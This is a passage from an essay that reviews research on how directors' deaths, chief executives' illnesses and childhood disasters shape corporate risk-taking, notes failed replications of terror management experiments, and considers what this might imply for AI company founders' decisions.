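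According to Rice Business' *You Can't Take It With You*, the researchers studied 296 deaths between 2002 and 2012, excluding those of executives and independent board chairs because losing someone in those jobs could disrupt the company enough to prevent a deal. They also looked at chief executives who sat on another company's board when one of its directors died. These executives made few acquisitions at their own companies afterwards, even though those companies had lost nobody. So the death of someone they knew, and not just a gap on the board, probably affected their decisions.

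Companies where a director had died made almost 4% fewer acquisitions than the comparison companies, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and the total value of their deals was 18% lower.

The researchers considered two theories that make opposite predictions about acquisitions. Terror management theory holds that people who are reminded of death cling more strongly to their culture's values and seek self-esteem, so that some part of them seems to outlast their bodies. In American business, where wealth and fame count for a lot, that should lead to more acquisitions. Posttraumatic growth theory holds that a death makes people reconsider such goals and care more about relationships and personal growth, which should lead to fewer acquisitions.

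The results fit posttraumatic growth theory. They are also some evidence against the legacy motive, because executives who wanted to be remembered for building a great company should have bought more businesses when reminded that their time was short. On average, these executives bought fewer. Some may still have wanted a legacy but looked for it outside the company, which would fit the finding about nonprofit boards.

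### When the chief executive is ill or bereaved

An executive's own illness can both remind him of death and change how long he is likely to live, while a director's death only reminds him of death. Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, used an automated program and manual checks to search for serious illnesses among American chief executives, and for serious illnesses or deaths among their close relatives, from 1992 to 2015. More than 70,000 searches produced 60 usable cases. The executive was ill in 29, a relative had died in 29, and a relative was ill in two.

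The researchers compared each company with one of similar size, profitability and market valuation, from three years before the event to up to three years after it. Relative to the comparison companies, research and development spending as a share of assets fell by 0.75 percentage points, about a quarter of its pre-event average of 3.10%. Capital spending, on things like buildings and equipment, fell by 1.84 points, about 28% of its pre-event average of 6.52%.

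The companies instead paid out more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and total payouts rose by about 2.4% of assets. Profitability and share returns also improved, and the researchers found no sign that the executives had manipulated the accounts or increased their own pay.

At an AI company, the same cuts would mean fewer chips and less research, which would slow progress. A leader with a strong survival motive should instead spend more on research when he falls ill, hoping it will produce a cure. The average result therefore doesn't support the idea that illness makes executives invest more in the future.

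Aktas and colleagues think the cuts came from shorter *career horizons*, meaning that the executives expected to stay in the job for less time after these events, rather than from fear of death. Executives did leave sooner after such an event, even allowing for the usual retirement age. Someone who expects to leave in two years gains less from a project that will pay off in ten. He may also be more willing to end a pet project that has been wasting money, which could explain why the companies performed better.

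A short career horizon could make an AI leader's decisions either safer or more dangerous. He might cancel an expensive training run that would produce a riskier model. He might also release an existing model early to improve this year's results, or cut safety research that won't be useful until AI is more powerful. The spending totals in this study can't distinguish between these responses, because a company's research budget would cover both capability and safety work.

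Unlike Shi and colleagues, the researchers found no significant change in acquisitions. With only 60 events, they could easily have missed a 4% fall. Half of the events were bereavements or a relative's illness, which may affect a person differently from their own diagnosis.

Their search also shows how hard it would be to test whether illness affects AI leaders' decisions. American chief executives don't have to disclose an illness while they can still do their jobs. Sergio Marchionne, who ran the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, had treatment for cancer for more than a year before he died in 2018, and neither the company nor its investors knew. An AI company could therefore change its pace after a diagnosis that outsiders don't learn about until years later, if ever.

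### Disasters in childhood

Encountering death in childhood can affect how executives handle risk decades later, but not always in the same direction. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) traced the birthplaces of 1,508 American chief executives who ran large companies between 1992 and 2012, and counted deaths from natural disasters in each executive's home county between the ages of 5 and 15.

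They put executives whose counties had suffered the most deaths for their population, the top tenth, in an "extreme" group. Those whose counties had suffered some deaths, but fewer, formed a moderate group, and the rest had lived through no fatal disaster. The groups later ran their companies differently:

| Childhood exposure | Debt as a share of assets, compared with no fatal disaster | Cash as a share of assets, compared with no fatal disaster | Acquisitions |
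|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | About 3.4 points higher | 1.2 points lower | More |
| Extreme | About 3.7 points lower | 2.2 points higher | Fewer |

Companies run by the moderate group were also more likely to go bankrupt, and investors reacted less favorably to their acquisitions. The researchers think that people who live through a disaster without seeing its worst effects learn that danger is survivable, while those who see many deaths learn how severe the consequences can be.

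The researchers had to assume that the executives grew up where they were born. To test this, they assigned each executive a random birth county, and the effect disappeared. They also compared executives from counties that had suffered a major disaster with executives of the same age from unaffected counties within 100 miles, and found much the same pattern. These checks make it less likely that the result comes from general differences between regions or generations.

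More than half the executives were in the moderate group, so in this study exposure to death more often went with boldness than with caution. Using this result to explain any particular AI leader would be a mistake. Amodei and Kurzweil each lost a father, but both were adults at the time, and losing a parent is different from living in a county that floods. The study gives reason to doubt any simple rule that contact with death makes people either reckless or careful.

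### A common result, with exceptions

All four studies suggest that thoughts or experiences of death can change what a company does. Most of the changes after an encounter with death or illness in adulthood were towards caution, or at least less expansion.

| Study | Event | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 89 deaths of directors | More good practices, mainly towards staff and in products | More concern for others, especially insiders |
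| Shi and colleagues | 296 deaths of independent directors | Fewer and smaller acquisitions | More cautious |
| Aktas and colleagues | 60 illnesses or bereavements | Less research and capital spending, higher payouts | Less expansion, possibly more short-term thinking |
| Bernile and colleagues | Fatal disasters in the childhoods of 1,508 executives | Less debt after extreme exposure, more after moderate exposure | Either, depending on severity |

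This evidence counts against some critics' assumption that an executive who thinks about death will take bigger risks. It also counts against the claim that private feelings never affect large companies, because the companies studied had boards, shareholders and rivals too. An AI leader's feelings about death could therefore in principle influence company policy, though no record so far shows that they have affected a risk decision.

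The risks in these studies differ from the most important risk in AI. An executive who borrows too much may bankrupt the company and lose his job, but he will survive, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the leader who caused it. After a colleague dies, an executive might become more careful with his own life but not with his company's finances, or the reverse.

### Failed replications in the laboratory

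Much of the psychological theory behind the executive studies comes from laboratory experiments, many of which haven't held up. In the usual design, some volunteers spend a few minutes writing about their own death, while others write about something like dental pain or watching television. After a short distraction, American volunteers read an essay that praises or criticises the United States. Terror management theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their country more strongly.

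An influential review of 277 experiments found a moderate effect on average. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) then reported in *Many Labs 4* that 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants in total, had tried to repeat one of the best-known experiments. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed the replication themselves, but neither group found the effect.

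Those laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the experiment then, presumably because Americans' feelings about their country were so unsettled. The timing can't explain every later failure. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported five studies that set out to extend the theory but couldn't reproduce its basic effect. When they combined the results, the average effect didn't differ significantly from zero. They say online recruitment or cultural change might be responsible, and they don't claim to have refuted the theory.

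Selective publication may explain part of the earlier success, since experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether people reminded of death follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was small to medium, at 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several no longer differed from zero.

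In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested about 3,400 people who had written about either death or dental pain. Those who had written about death were more likely to complete a fragment such as "COFF_ _" as "coffin" instead of "coffee", especially if they did it immediately after writing. So it is easy to make people think of death, but much less certain that these thoughts change what they value.

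This matters for the finding about social responsibility because Chen and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that reminders of death make people give more to charity. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, that tested whether such reminders affect helpfulness and patriotism. Neither effect replicated.

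The failed experiments weaken the explanation that awareness of death caused the changes at real companies. They don't invalidate the company results, though, because a colleague's death is a far stronger experience than a few minutes of writing, and an executive may think about it for months. Selective publication could also have exaggerated the effects in the executive studies, especially those with only 60 or 89 events, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

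### Why AI founders might react differently

Most executives have no product that could plausibly save their lives. After a colleague dies, the chief executive of a supermarket chain may decide to spend more time with his family, since another acquisition won't help him live longer. A chief executive who thinks his company is close to ending ageing might instead work harder. A wish to do something lasting for others could also lead him to move faster, if he believes faster AI is the best way to help. Amodei responded to his father's death by studying biology and then AI. Brin and Simo instead backed research on the conditions that concerned them, which a founder could do without changing his AI company's release schedule.

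A closer comparison would be drug company executives who fall ill with a disease their own company is trying to treat. If they increased research on that disease while other sick executives cut research, that would suggest that the chance of a cure changes how people respond to illness. It would also be useful to know whether they shortened safety trials or spent more on them, since an executive who planned to take the drug himself would have reasons to do either.

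Founders also differ from hired managers in ways that could change how they respond. The executives in the study of illness and bereavement were 58 on average and had been in the job about ten years, so many were probably thinking about retirement. Altman is 41 and Amodei 43. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he would be hard to remove. If sick executives cut research mainly because they expect to leave the job soon, a founder who intends to stay for life might not cut it at all. A founder may also see the company as his life's work, and so care more about what becomes of it after he dies.

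Apple shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2016), Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau note that Apple had no long-term debt for most of Steve Jobs's time as chief executive, but borrowed and bought back shares under Tim Cook. They also note that disasters killed more people in San Francisco, where Jobs was born, during his formative years than in Mobile, Alabama, where Cook was born, during his. But Jobs was a founder and Cook a hired successor, and Apple was much richer by the time Cook took over. Any of these differences could explain the change in borrowing, so the researchers needed data on more than a thousand other executives.

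Nobody can collect a sample like that from frontier developers. The smallest effect a study can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size, so a study of five events could detect only effects at least about eight times as large as the smallest that Shi and colleagues could detect with 296. Even if a founder's illness shifted release dates by several months, researchers could hardly distinguish that shift from the ordinary variation in the time between releases.

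Chen and colleagues suggest that chief executives whose priorities change may have little room to act on them in industries with cutthroat competition, and that some might resign instead. Studies could easily miss those who resign. Aktas and colleagues, for example, had to exclude 16 cases in which a new chief executive took over within a year of the illness or bereavement, because they needed to observe the same person before and after it. If the AI leaders most affected by facing death are also the most likely to leave, the release decisions of those who remain will provide little evidence about those who left.
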